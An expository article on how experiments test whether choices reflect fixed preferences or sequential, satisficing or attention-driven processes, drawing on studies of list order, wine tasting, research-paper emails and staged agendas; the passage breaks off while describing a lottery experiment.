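# Testing whether choices reveal sequential or attention-driven processes

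## What a fixed preference predicts when the same options are presented differently

Economists usually infer what people want from what they pick. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that the person looked at every option and took the best one. Other processes can lead to the same choice. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described people who go through options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. Later researchers proposed that people lean towards whatever they look at longest. To tell these processes apart, experimenters change the order, grouping, layout or visibility of the same options, or record what a person does while deciding.

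A canteen's menu card lists soup, then curry, then salad, and a customer orders the curry. She may like curry best. She may have read down the card, rejected the soup and stopped at the curry because it was good enough. Or she may have looked longest at the curry because it was in the middle, which made her more likely to choose it. If the canteen moves the curry to the bottom of the card, a customer who likes curry best will still order it. If she stops at the first acceptable dish, she will order the salad, provided she finds it acceptable. If she looks longest at the middle of the card, the salad now has the advantage. Reversing the card would be a worse test, because the curry would stay in the middle and both the preference and attention explanations would predict that she orders it again.

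### Menus, rankings and consideration

The three dishes form a menu, the set of options available in one decision. A choice function C assigns to every menu the option the person picks from it, so here C({soup, curry, salad}) = curry. The customer has a fixed preference if her ranking of the dishes, such as curry above salad above soup, stays the same however the canteen prints the card.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, include presentation in the choice function by pairing each menu A with a frame f. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but may still affect the choice, which is written c(A, f). If a person has a fixed preference with no ties and examines every option without error, then c(A, f) = c(A, g) for any two frames f and g. The order in which dishes are listed is a frame, but a note that the soup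 has gone cold is not, because a sensible customer would take it into account.

What the customer prefers is separate from whether she examines every dish. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) defines the consideration set as the part of the menu that a person actually evaluates. If the customer never reached the salad, her consideration set was {soup, curry}, so ordering the curry is no evidence that she likes it more than salad. Caplin (2016) similarly notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that picking an orange when an apple is also available means something different if the person didn't notice the apple. An attention rule gives the probability of each possible consideration set. For example, the customer might read only the first two dishes on 70% of days and all three on the other 30%.

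Satisficing is Simon's name for evaluating options one after another and stopping at the first whose value reaches a threshold, called the reservation level. A customer who will settle for anything she rates 5 out of 10 orders the first dish on the menu that she rates 5 or more. Authors make different predictions about what a satisficer chooses when no option reaches the threshold. In Dean's lecture notes *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, the satisficer takes the best option on the menu, whereas in Salant and Rubinstein's version the satisficer takes the last option on the list.

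People also choose differently from the same menu on different days. In a random utility model, each choice is the top available option on a ranking drawn anew from a distribution that does not depend on the menu. If a customer ranks curry first on 60% of days and salad first on the rest, she orders curry 60% of the time. The model implies regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another. If the restaurant adds a pie, curry's share may fall below 60% but cannot rise, because any ranking that puts curry first on the longer menu also puts it first on the shorter one. If the distribution of rankings also stays the same when the menu's layout changes, so do the shares, but this is an extra assumption that a theorist can drop. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) considers random utility in which choices vary with the frame, or how the options are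 presented.

### Path independence

Menus also come in parts. A person may choose from one shelf, then from another, and then between the two winners. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied choice functions for which this makes no difference. For any two menus S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

The left side is the choice from all the options at once, and the right side is the choice between the option chosen from S and the one chosen from T.

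A person with a strict ranking who examines every option satisfies the equation. Let m be the option she ranks highest in S and T together. It belongs to at least one of them, say S. Nothing in S ranks above m, so m wins there. The winner in T is either m itself or something she ranks lower, so m also wins the final round. The ranking has to be strict because if she is indifferent between soup and curry and settles the tie arbitrarily, the two sides of the equation can differ even though she has made no mistake. Random noise in her judgement can have the same effect.

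Limited consideration can also break the equation. An example from Salant and Rubinstein carries over to the canteen. A customer likes salad best, curry next and soup least, but she notices soup first, curry second and salad third, and she can only consider two dishes. From the full card she considers soup and curry, and orders curry. If the canteen splits the card into {soup, curry} and {salad}, she picks curry from the first part and salad from the second, then considers both in the final round and orders salad. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but the first stage of the split removes soup, which leaves her able to consider salad alongside curry.

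Someone can pass the test without maximising a fixed preference. Dean points out that a satisficer who always searches in the same order behaves exactly like someone maximising a ranking. She therefore also satisfies path independence, and a ranking inferred from her choices would reflect both her tastes and her search order. Experimenters therefore need to vary the order and to know something about the options' values independently of the choices.

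### Three ways of holding values fixed

One solution is to pay people an amount of money that depends on the option they choose, so that the experimenter knows the ranking of anyone who prefers more money to less. These amounts are called induced values, after the "induced value theory" of Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, offered New York University students menus of 10, 20 or 40 prizes, each a sum of dollars written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", with three or seven operations. When the prizes appeared as plain numbers, the students almost always chose the best one, which is good evidence that they ranked the prizes by amount. With the sums in words and no time limit, 22 students making 657 choices missed the best prize almost 38% of the time. They gave up $3.12 a round on average, or 17% of the largest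 available amount.

Paying people according to the option they choose sets the value of each option but does not control how much effort it takes to find the best one. A student who stops adding because it is tedious may be doing as well as she can by her own standards, so missing the best option is a mistake only when compared with examining every option without effort. The method also replaces judgments of taste with arithmetic, and people may search a page of sums differently from a shelf of jam. When the options are lotteries, the payments do not determine how a person ranks them, because people differ in how much risk they will take.

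With random assignment, the experimenter doesn't need to know anyone's ranking. The experimenter randomly divides people into two groups and shows both groups the same menu, presented differently to each. Tastes are then the same in both groups on average, so any difference in choices beyond chance comes from the presentation. This requires the experimenter to do the assigning. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* deals with the opposite case, in which the menus people face result from some selection, so an analyst sees only a selected version of the choice rule.

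Random assignment doesn't show which people would choose differently if they saw the other card. Suppose 60% choose curry from the first card and 45% from the second. At least 15% of people would then order differently depending on the card, but the figure could be as high as 95%, if 55% would choose curry only from the first card and 40% only from the second. Even if the two groups chose curry equally often, many people could still order differently depending on the card, with the changes cancelling out. A difference between the groups also doesn't show which card led to better choices. Showing both cards to the same person helps identify who changes, but memory of the first choice can affect the second.

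In the third approach, each person rates every item beforehand and the experimenter builds menus from the ratings. This works with real tastes and gives a value for each person and item, but ratings are noisy judgements, made about one item at a time and often on a coarse scale. If a person rates curry 7 and salad 6 and then picks the salad, the presentation may have swayed her, or she may have liked salad more all along and rated them inaccurately. A rating scale also requires a single number, though a person may not have an exact one to report. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hat that someone values at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no precise point at which money becomes better than the hat.

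### Four hypotheses about the process

Under the hypothesis of full evaluation with noise, the person examines every option but sometimes misjudges, for example by reading all ten sums and getting one wrong. Errors should become more common as the sums get longer and the prizes get closer in value, but an option's place on the screen should not matter. This noise is hard to tell from changeable taste. Caplin recalls that H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak saw the difficulty in 1960, in the paper that introduced tests of random utility. Someone who sometimes picks a and sometimes b may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or may perceive the difference perfectly and find them almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and thought that choice probabilities alone could not separate them.

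Sequential search means evaluating options one after another and keeping the best found so far. A searcher who goes through the entire menu ends up with the same option as someone who takes it in all at once, so the order of presentation leaves a trace only if she stops early. When should she stop? Dean's notes derive the answer for a person who knows the distribution f from which values come, pays a cost k to examine each further option, and can always go back to one already seen. She should continue as long as the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The reservation level u* is the point where the two are equal:

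k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*.

Suppose prizes are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $20. The right side is then (20 − u*)²/40, and a person who would pay up to 90 cents to avoid reading one more sum has a reservation level of $14. If she sees prizes of $12, $15 and $18 in that order, she stops at $15, but if the order is reversed, she takes $18. If reading costs her only 10 cents, her reservation level rises to $18 and she finds the best prize in either order. The hypothesis therefore predicts that order matters less as the cost of reading falls, whereas someone who evaluates everything would show no effect of order at any cost. Simon's satisficer need not calculate any of this. Her threshold may be a rule of thumb, so it could stay the same when the cost changes.

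Under limited consideration, a person chooses the best of the options she considers. She may consider only a few because she stops searching early, follows a habit, filters quickly by price, or never scrolls down. Suppose the customer who reads only the first two dishes on 70% of days likes salad best and curry second. When salad is at the bottom of the card, she orders curry 70% of the time and salad 30%. A random utility model in which she ranks curry first on 70% of days gives the same shares. If salad moves up to second place, above the curry, limited consideration predicts that she orders salad every day, while the random utility model still predicts 70% curry and 30% salad. Limited consideration gives such a precise prediction here only because the attention rule specifies which dishes she reads. Without restrictions on that rule, the model could fit any choices.

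The fourth hypothesis is that attention changes how much an option's value counts. The person considers all the options, but gives more weight to an option while she is looking at it. Salant and Rubinstein describe a simple related model in which a buyer multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and picks the highest result. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, which applies the idea to gaze, noisy evidence about the options accumulates until the balance reaches a bound, and the value of any option the person isn't looking at is discounted. Suppose curry is worth 6, salad is worth 5, and an option out of view counts for half. If a customer divides her time equally, the average inputs are 4.5 for curry and 3.75 for salad. If she spends 70% of it on the salad, they are 3.9 and 4.25, and she becomes more likely to order the salad. If curry were worth 10,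 it would be ahead again. Under limited consideration, by contrast, a dish outside the consideration set is never chosen, however good it is.

A single decision can involve more than one of these processes. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose between items. People chose well among the items they saw, but they also looked more often at certain regions of the display, which biased their choices.

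### When the presentation carries information or changes the ranking

A person may also respond to the presentation because she learns something from it, a possibility that none of the four hypotheses covers. Caplin notes that it would not be surprising if people believed the top item on a list was more likely to be the best one. Someone with that belief would favour the top of the list even if her preference were fixed, and she might well be right to. In *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008), Emir Kamenica showed that a firm's range of products can also give buyers information about what they will get, and that using it rationally can lead them to break the usual rules of consistent choice.

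This argument is most developed for wording. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are logically equivalent, but a speaker who picks the first may be hinting that the treatment is good. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, therefore proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested the idea in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors, which gave the listener less reason to trust a hint. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced the effect only occasionally. Inference therefore seems to explain part of the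 effect of wording. It is unclear whether it explains as much of the effect of order or layout, since a list has no obvious speaker.

Experimenters can weaken this rival explanation by placing options at random and telling subjects so. In one experiment, Caplin and colleagues told subjects that a prize's position on the screen, its complexity and its value were independent of one another. Subjects then had no good reason to expect better prizes at the top of the screen, though they may still have favored it out of a habit picked up from years of reading ranked lists.

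The presentation may also change the preference itself, or settle one that was never complete. McKenzie and colleagues describe someone who weights the first attribute between two and three times as heavily as the second. She definitely prefers an item scoring (5, 5) to one scoring (4, 6), but her weights don't determine a choice between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5). If she chooses (5, 5) under one presentation and (4, 7.5) under another, she has made no error, because she had no fixed ranking of the two.

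Salant and Rubinstein define a class of choice functions in which each frame has its own ranking and the person picks the top option on it. Satisficing from a list belongs to that class, because for any given order, one can write down a ranking that produces the satisficer's choices. So with ordinary goods, final choices from reordered lists cannot distinguish a person who stops early from one whose tastes depend on the order. Money prizes make the two much easier to distinguish, because it is hard to believe that moving $18 down a list makes anyone like it less than $15.

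### Sequential displays and sequential processes

The word "sequential" can describe what the experimenter shows or what the person does. In *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026), it describes the display, because people see options one pair at a time rather than all together. Caplin and colleagues showed students all 10 to 40 sums at once, but most of the students appear to have worked through them one at a time.

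People can also see options in sequence but evaluate them together. Someone who views flats on successive days may keep notes and compare them all after the last viewing. If she does better than someone who saw every flat on one page, that is evidence about displays. She may have read each description more carefully, or remembered more of it, without ever using a threshold or discarding a flat along the way. To establish a sequential process, an experimenter needs either a prediction that follows only from such a process or process data, meaning observations from before the final choice such as eye movements, response times or provisional picks. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, argue for provisional picks. A final choice of one option over another may only mean that the person was unaware of the better one, but someone who picks an option and later replaces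 it must have known about both.

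## Lists shown in different orders

People often meet their options one after another, as with job offers or search results. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) therefore defines choice on lists instead of menus. A list is a sequence of distinct options, and a choice function from lists, D, picks one option from each list. D(soup, curry, salad) and D(salad, curry, soup) can differ even though the menu is the same.

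### Dividing a list

Their main axiom, partition independence, carries Plott's path independence over to lists. Cut a list into a first part L₁ and a second part L₂ without changing the order. Choosing from each part and then from the list of two winners must give the same result as choosing from the whole list:

D(L₁, L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

Rubinstein and Salant prove that this axiom is equivalent to another condition, that removing an option she did not choose never changes her choice. They also show that the people who satisfy it are those who behave as if they ranked the options, possibly with ties, and took either the first or the last of the options tied for best. The rule can be "first" for one group of tied options and "last" for another, but it cannot vary within a group. For example, an employer who grades all the candidates and hires the top-graded one who interviewed first satisfies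 the axiom, but an employer who hires the middle one of the top-graded candidates does not.

An experimenter can recover a person's ranking by offering her each pair of options in both orders. If she chooses A over B both times, A ranks above B. If she chooses whichever comes first, the two are tied and her tie-breaking rule is "first"; if she chooses whichever comes second, the rule is "last". Partition independence guarantees that these pairwise results form a single ranking. If the order never affects her choice, she has a fixed preference with no ties.

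A satisficer passes this test too. She treats all acceptable options as tied for best and takes the first. If nothing is acceptable, Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer takes the last option on the list, so the unacceptable options form a second tied group with the rule "last". Dean's satisficer takes the best of them, so they have an ordinary ranking. Both versions satisfy partition independence, so researchers cannot use the axiom to distinguish a satisficer from someone who examines everything and is indifferent among the acceptable options.

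### Three options in six orders

With induced values, the experimenter knows that the participant is not indifferent between the options. Suppose options A, B and C pay $10, $8 and $5. Someone who examines all three and wants more money chooses A whatever order they are listed in. The table shows three people who don't always choose A.

| Order shown | Stops at the first option worth $7 or more | Takes the better of the first two | Examines all, but adds $3 to the first |
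|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A | A |
| A, C, B | A | A | A |
| B, A, C | B | A | B |
| B, C, A | B | B | B |
| C, A, B | A | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | B | A |
| Total | A 3, B 3 | A 4, B 2 | A 4, B 2 |

The satisficer and the two-item reader choose differently only when the order is B, A, C. The satisficer stops at B and never sees A, while the two-item reader sees both and takes A. The two-item reader also violates partition independence. She takes B from the list C, B, A, but if the experimenter splits it into (C, B) and (A), she picks B and A from the parts, then A from those two.

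The person in the last column has what Rubinstein and Salant call place-dependent rationality, which means she values an option differently depending on where it appears. She has the same totals as the two-item reader, even though she examines every option and the two-item reader doesn't. Their choices differ only in the orders B, A, C and C, B, A, so an experimenter who reports only totals leaves out the evidence that distinguishes them.

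Groups of satisficers with different thresholds are harder to distinguish from two-item readers. If two-thirds of the satisficers have a threshold of $7 and the rest have a threshold of $9, the group chooses A four times in six overall, the same as a group of two-item readers. The choices from individual orders still distinguish the two groups. Two-item readers all choose A when the order is B, A, C and B when it is B, C, A, whereas two-thirds of the satisficers choose B in both cases.

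Some other mixtures produce the same choices as each other in every order. Suppose half of one group reads only the first option and half reads all three. In a second group, half are satisficers who accept anything worth $5 or more, and half hold out for $9. Someone who reads only the first option makes the same choice as someone who accepts any option, and someone who reads all three makes the same choice as someone who holds out for $9. No set of final choices from these six lists could therefore distinguish the two groups. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) considers a harder case, in which satisficers agree on what the options are worth but differ in their thresholds and search orders, and an analyst sees only how often people choose each option.

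### Why final choices rarely refute satisficing

If the analyst doesn't know the values either, he or she can't distinguish a satisficer with a fixed search order from someone maximising a ranking. With a threshold of $7 and the order B, A, C, the satisficer chooses as if she ranked B above A and A above C.

Satisficing can fit any choice frequencies if the search order changes and the analyst can't see it, as Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) prove in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*. The proof assumes that every option is acceptable, so people take whatever they come to first, and that in each menu, each option comes first exactly as often as people choose it. Suppose people choose A 10% of the time from {A, B} and 20% of the time from {A, B, C}. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can fit it. But satisficing can fit it if we assume that people came to A first in 10%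 of searches of the small menu and 20% of searches of the large one.

To make the theory testable, Aguiar and colleagues assume that no two options are equally good and that every option has some chance of coming first in every menu. The acceptable options are then the ones that people sometimes choose from every menu containing them. Choices can vary only among acceptable options, and the preferences they reveal must not form a cycle. For example, if people choose B half the time from {B, C}, B must be acceptable. They should then sometimes come to B first in {A, B} and choose it. If they never do, the model is wrong. However, data always pass the test if people sometimes choose every option from every menu. A few careless choices can produce such data, so the test is weak with real people.

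A further restriction is that search orders come from the same distribution in every menu, as they might if a book with a bright pink cover always tended to catch the eye first. With both restrictions, satisficing becomes a special case of random utility and must satisfy regularity. If the analyst keeps the common distribution but allows some options never to come first, satisficing and random utility fit exactly the same data, because each ranking in the random utility model can be interpreted as the search order of someone who accepts anything. A violation of regularity would not refute satisficing in general. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) shows that a satisficer whose threshold depends on the menu can violate regularity.

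### What the displayed order adds

An experimenter who randomises the order knows how often each option appeared first. If people search in the order displayed, a defender of satisficing can no longer choose those frequencies to fit the data. Aguiar and colleagues show how much the frequencies matter with an example that uses the same six orders but makes them unequally likely, so that B, A, C comes up a third of the time. A satisficer who accepts A and B but not C then chooses A three-eighths of the time, instead of the half expected when all orders are equally likely.

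It also helps to record which order each person saw. A satisficer who works down a list decides whether to take the first option before she sees the rest. The share of people who choose B should therefore be the same for the list B, A, C as for B, C, A, whatever mix of thresholds people have. If swapping the last two options changes that share by more than chance would explain, people are not all satisficing from the top down. Some may be reading two items before they choose, or comparing everything.

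The weak point is the assumption that people search in the order displayed. They mostly do when choosing among sums of money, but in other tasks they have reasons to skip around. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal with time to read only three of seven arbitrarily numbered papers. About 39% chose papers 1, 2 and 3, but 19% chose 1, 4 and 7, the first, middle and last. Paper 1 was in 79% of the samples and paper 5 in only 14%. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest how a person with a fixed ranking could violate regularity. If two more papers were added to the end of the list, paper 5 would be in the middle, and more people might read it and discover that it was the best.

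An experimenter who can see which options people look at doesn't need to assume a search order. Dean (2017) points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that a satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she looked at them all. Someone who decides in advance how many options to look at may choose an earlier one. If the list is ordered B, A, C, the satisficer looks only at B, while the two-item reader looks at B and A.

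### Glasses of the same wine

The best way to hold the options fixed is to make them identical. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 students and local residents in Ontario that they would taste local wines of one grape variety, but gave each person the same wine every time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to taste two, three, four or five samples, with about 25 seconds for each and ten seconds between them. Each person then named a favourite.

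With two glasses, about 70% of people preferred the first. In the longer sequences, people also chose the first glass more often than the second or third, and with four or five glasses they chose the last more often than those just before it. The researchers used a questionnaire to divide people by their knowledge of wine. Both groups favoured the first glass, but only the more knowledgeable group also favoured the last, and only in the longer sequences. There were only 13 to 21 knowledgeable tasters for each sequence length, so the difference between experts and novices is less certain than the advantage of the first glass.

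Stopping early can't explain this, because everyone tasted every sample. Mantonakis and colleagues propose that people kept a current favourite and compared each new glass with it. Suppose each new glass has a 30% chance of replacing the favourite. With two glasses, the first is chosen 70% of the time. With five, the first must win four comparisons, so it is chosen 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time. The last has to win only one and is chosen 30% of the time, while the second is chosen just 10% of the time. This process favours both ends of a long sequence. The researchers had expected knowledgeable tasters to make these comparisons more consistently than novices, which would explain why only the knowledgeable group favoured the last glass. To fit the data closely, they also had to assume that later favourites were harder to replace. They added that assumption after seeing the results, so the close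 fit is weak evidence for it.

The process is sequential, but the result doesn't refute a fixed preference. Tasters had no reason to rank one glass above another, and under Rubinstein and Salant's theorem, someone with a fixed preference can take the first or last of several equally good options. A mixture of people who take the first and people who take the last would favour both ends, although it wouldn't explain why some people chose a glass in the middle. Because only position separated the options, the experiment can't show how much better a later wine would have to be to overcome the advantage of the first.

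Rubinstein and Salant also describe an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson in which the products differed. People saw ten products and, after the first two, decided at each step whether to keep their current choice or switch to the new product. Among those who went on to buy, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second, compared with 10% each if position made no difference. Because the experimenters imposed the one-at-a-time comparison, the result shows how such a process affects choices but not whether people adopt it on their own.

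### Lists of papers sent by email

*It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of order outside the laboratory, using the weekly email of new research papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which then went to more than 23,000 subscribers. The readers, mostly economists, choose among papers that differ and can stop reading at any point. The study covered 2,110 papers over 104 weeks, about 20 a week. The first paper on the list received about 33% more views and 29% more downloads than other papers that week, and in an overlapping sample of papers it received 27% more citations. The last paper received about 10% more views and 17% more downloads, but no clear increase in citations.

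During the study, NBER staff numbered papers as they cleared administrative checks, and the list followed those numbers rather than a formally randomised order. A paper's position was unrelated to most measures of its quality, such as whether it had a highly cited author, but it depended on the day of submission and on delays. Feenberg and colleagues controlled for both. The NBER began randomising the order in September 2015, after learning of these findings.

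In *Being in the Right Place*, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) randomised the order of papers in some emails from New Economics Papers, a free service whose editors usually put the most interesting papers near the top. Over five months, they shuffled the papers in 180 emails and left another 350 emails as the editors had arranged them. Subscribers didn't know about the experiment. The top paper received 57% more downloads than the average paper in the unaltered emails and 42% more in the shuffled ones, so the editors' judgement accounts for only part of its advantage. The last paper in the shuffled emails received 23% more downloads than average, and clearly more than the one just above it.

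Satisficing from the top down explains some of this, since readers who stop once they have found enough papers should pay less attention to the ones further down. Feenberg and colleagues found that views fell steadily by about 1% for each place down the list, but the jump at the top was far larger. They think that most readers were skimming and that a few prominent positions got most of the attention. Different thresholds could produce the same jump, if some readers open the first paper whatever it is and others keep looking until they find something they really want. When the first paper had a star author, the second seemed to get fewer downloads, as satisficing predicts, but this finding rests on only five weeks of data.

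The last paper's advantage is harder to explain by satisficing. Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer takes the last option when nothing is good enough, but a subscriber who finds nothing interesting can close the email. Subscribers can also download several papers, so downloading one doesn't mean rejecting another. The emails are therefore better evidence about where people look than about how they choose a single option.

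Harris and colleagues used download times to see whether people worked down the list. In 6,370 cases, someone downloaded at least two papers from one email. They started with the highest-listed of their chosen papers 76% of the time and the lowest 18%. Among those who downloaded three or more, 67% went strictly downwards and between 27% and 30% went in neither direction consistently. A reader may read all the titles from the top before downloading from the bottom, so the order of downloads is an imperfect guide to the order of search. The published version, *Being in the right place* (Harris, Novarese and Wilson, 2021), concludes that readers tire as they go down the list and then come back up. On this account, the last paper does well because readers meet it first on the way back.

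### Memory, contrast and inference

Position can affect choice through memory even if people don't stop early. People recall the first and last items in a sequence better than those in the middle. A taster may prefer the first glass because they remember it most vividly, and memory could explain why both the first and last wines had an advantage in the wine experiment. Memory is a weaker explanation for position effects in an email, where all the titles remain available, although Feenberg and colleagues suggest that interrupted readers may go back later to the positions they remember. A direct test would give people the same sequence with and without a written record of their earlier impressions. If memory causes the advantage of the first and last options, the record should reduce it.

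People may also judge an option by contrast with the one before it. An $8 prize may look better straight after a $5 one than after a $10 one. In the six-order example, contrast would help B when the order is A, C, B, whereas the satisficer, the two-item reader and the person who favours the first position all choose A. Rubinstein and Salant cite experiments by David Houston and colleagues in which people preferred the second of two options when the options shared their bad features and had different good ones, but preferred the first when they shared their good features and had different bad ones. This fits the idea that people judge the new option by its distinctive features. Such contrasts can't explain the wine results, because the glasses did not differ. In randomised lists each option follows every other equally often, so contrast should mostly average out across positions, though the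 first option has nothing before it to be contrasted with.

It is harder to rule out that people infer quality from position. Subscribers to New Economics Papers could reasonably expect the best papers at the top, and nobody told them about the shuffling. Harris and colleagues reject this as a full explanation, because someone who expects quality to fall steadily down the list has no reason to favour the last paper over the one above it. That is a good argument about the bottom of the list, but inference may still play a part at the top, since the two advantages may have different causes. The NBER's list gave readers less reason to expect the best paper first, yet the first paper still did well there. A better test would be to tell readers that the order was random, as Caplin and colleagues told their subjects.

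The favoured position varies between settings, and none of these explanations predicts otherwise. In *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel notes that restaurant dishes do better at the beginning or end of a menu, supermarket bottles do better in the middle of a shelf, and candidates do best at the top of a ballot. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) found that people most often favoured the last whisky in records of 136 tastings of seven whiskies each. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, favoured the first dish when tasting blind. Both studies use records of real events, so the options may not have been equally good, as they were in the wine experiment.

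Order sometimes has no detectable effect. The Food Standards Agency's *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption* reports a randomised trial of online grocery choices in which a product's position made no difference to whether people chose it. The agency suggests that people already had firm preferences about groceries. Fixed preferences would produce this result, but it doesn't show that people examined every product. A shopper who wants her usual brand of milk can scroll until she finds it and ignore everything else on the page.

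## One menu decided at once or in stages

An experimenter can test path independence directly by giving people the same menu twice, once whole and once in parts, with a final choice among the options they picked from each part. Someone with a fixed preference and no ties should pick the same option both times if she examines every option and makes no mistakes.

### Agendas and elimination by aspects

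Marketing researchers studied staged choices as "agendas". *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (Hauser, 1986) defines an agenda as a sequence of constraints on the order in which a person selects or eliminates options. For example, a university department follows a top-down agenda if it first chooses a subfield and then looks for the best candidate within it. It follows a bottom-up agenda if it interviews everyone, picks the best candidate in each subfield and then compares those winners, as in a sports tournament. Plott's equation for path independence applies to bottom-up agendas.

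Whether an agenda should matter depends on how people choose. In the constant ratio model, every option has a weight u, and the probability of choosing option x from menu A is its share of the total:

P(x | A) = u(x) / Σ u(y), summed over all options y in A.

This model makes implausible predictions when options are similar. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk, and the dealer adds a second, almost identical Accord. The model now predicts that each car will be chosen a third of the time, so the Accords' combined share rises from 50% to 67%, although people who wanted the Buick have no new reason to give it up.

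The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects in 1972 to deal with this problem. The buyer picks a feature at random, with a chance in proportion to its weight, or importance, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose a shop sells four televisions, one for each combination of colour or black-and-white and console or portable. Colour and console each have a weight of 4, and black-and-white and portable each have a weight of 1. The buyer starts with colour 40% of the time, discards both black-and-white sets, and then picks console over portable 80% of the time. She can also reach the colour console by starting with console, so its total chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 64%.

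The table shows her choices under three agendas. In the top-down columns, the probability that she chooses a group equals its members' combined chances of being chosen from the full menu, as Hauser assumes.

| Television | All at once | Top-down: colour or black-and-white, then which set | Bottom-up: best colour set against best black-and-white set | Top-down: opposites grouped together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
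| Colour console | 64% | 64% | 64% | 54% |
| Colour portable | 16% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Black-and-white console | 16% | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Black-and-white portable | 4% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

Choosing between colour and black-and-white first changes nothing, because the agenda follows how the features divide the televisions. The last agenda groups the colour console with the black-and-white portable, and the other two televisions together. The weakest television's share then more than triples, because the buyer chooses it a fifth of the time after picking its group.

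Hauser proves that the constant ratio model is the only model that no top-down agenda can affect. With elimination by aspects, a top-down agenda makes no difference if it follows the structure of the features and that structure is a grid, as with the televisions, or a branching tree. Any other top-down agenda changes the probabilities, except with a few special sets of weights. Bottom-up agendas can affect both models. An experimenter who finds that a top-down agenda changes choices can therefore reject the constant ratio model, but finding no effect does not rule out elimination by aspects, because the agenda may match the features.

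*Preference Trees* (1979), by Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, proposes a model in which people work down a tree in order, for example choosing between Japanese and American cars, then between Honda and Toyota, then between two Hondas. Hauser reports that Tversky and Sattath supported the model with data on choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey. The paper also shows that, on a tree, this process gives exactly the same choice probabilities as elimination by aspects, in which features come up at random. Final choices therefore can't show which process a person used, though Hauser suggests that response times or asking people to think aloud might.

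Hauser's paper is theoretical. *Experiments in Constrained Choice* (Kahn, Moore and Glazer, 1987) followed a year later. Any experiment with a top-down agenda has to allow for people wanting to keep their options open. In one of Hauser's examples, a tour company sells a flight to Japan with free drinks, and a rival sells the same flight without the drinks but also offers Hong Kong. A traveller who must pick a company in January and a destination in June might sensibly choose the rival to keep Hong Kong open, then decide on Japan after all. She would end up with a worse trip than she could have had, without having made a mistake. Tournaments largely avoid this problem because people choose between individual options rather than groups from the start.

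### What noise alone predicts

Suppose X, Y and Z are equally attractive, and a person picks each a third of the time when she sees all three. Now suppose she chooses first between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z. If she judges the options afresh each time, X or Y must win twice to be her final choice, while Z must win only once. She therefore ends up with Z half the time, and with X and Y a quarter of the time each. She has considered every option and her tastes haven't changed, so a difference between choosing in stages and choosing all at once does not by itself show limited attention.

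The result depends on her judging the options afresh at each stage. If she keeps her first impression of each option, she chooses the one that impressed her most whether she decides at once or in stages, and each option still has a one-in-three chance. A random utility model therefore satisfies path independence when she uses the same ranking at every stage, but can violate it when she draws a new ranking each time.

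Noise can also make staging look helpful or harmful. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* argues that people choose better when they compare two options at a time. In its example, coffee is worth 8, juice 7 and tea 6. Someone who sees all three might overlook the coffee and take juice, but if she compares coffee with tea and then the winner with juice, she gets coffee. This assumes that she never makes a mistake when comparing two drinks. If the same numbers are weights in the constant ratio model, she chooses coffee 38% of the time from the full menu but only 30% of the time in that sequence, because she has to choose coffee twice. If coffee enters last, she chooses it 55% of the time. Averaged over the three possible sequences, the figure is 39%, almost the same as from the full menu. Experimenters therefore need to randomise when each option enters.

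### Sixteen lotteries in three formats

Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, tested choosing in stages with options that have a known ranking. Each menu contained sixteen lotteries, and each lottery covered some of the numbers from 1 to 12. After choosing a lottery, each participant drew from a shuffled deck of 100 numbered cards and won $25 if the lottery covered the number drawn. Participants could see beforehand how many cards had each number, so they could find a lottery's chance of winning by adding up the cards it covered. The best lottery paid out about 80% of the time and the worst about 34%. Since every lottery offered the same prize, anyone who wanted the money should have chosen the one most likely to pay, however they felt about risk.

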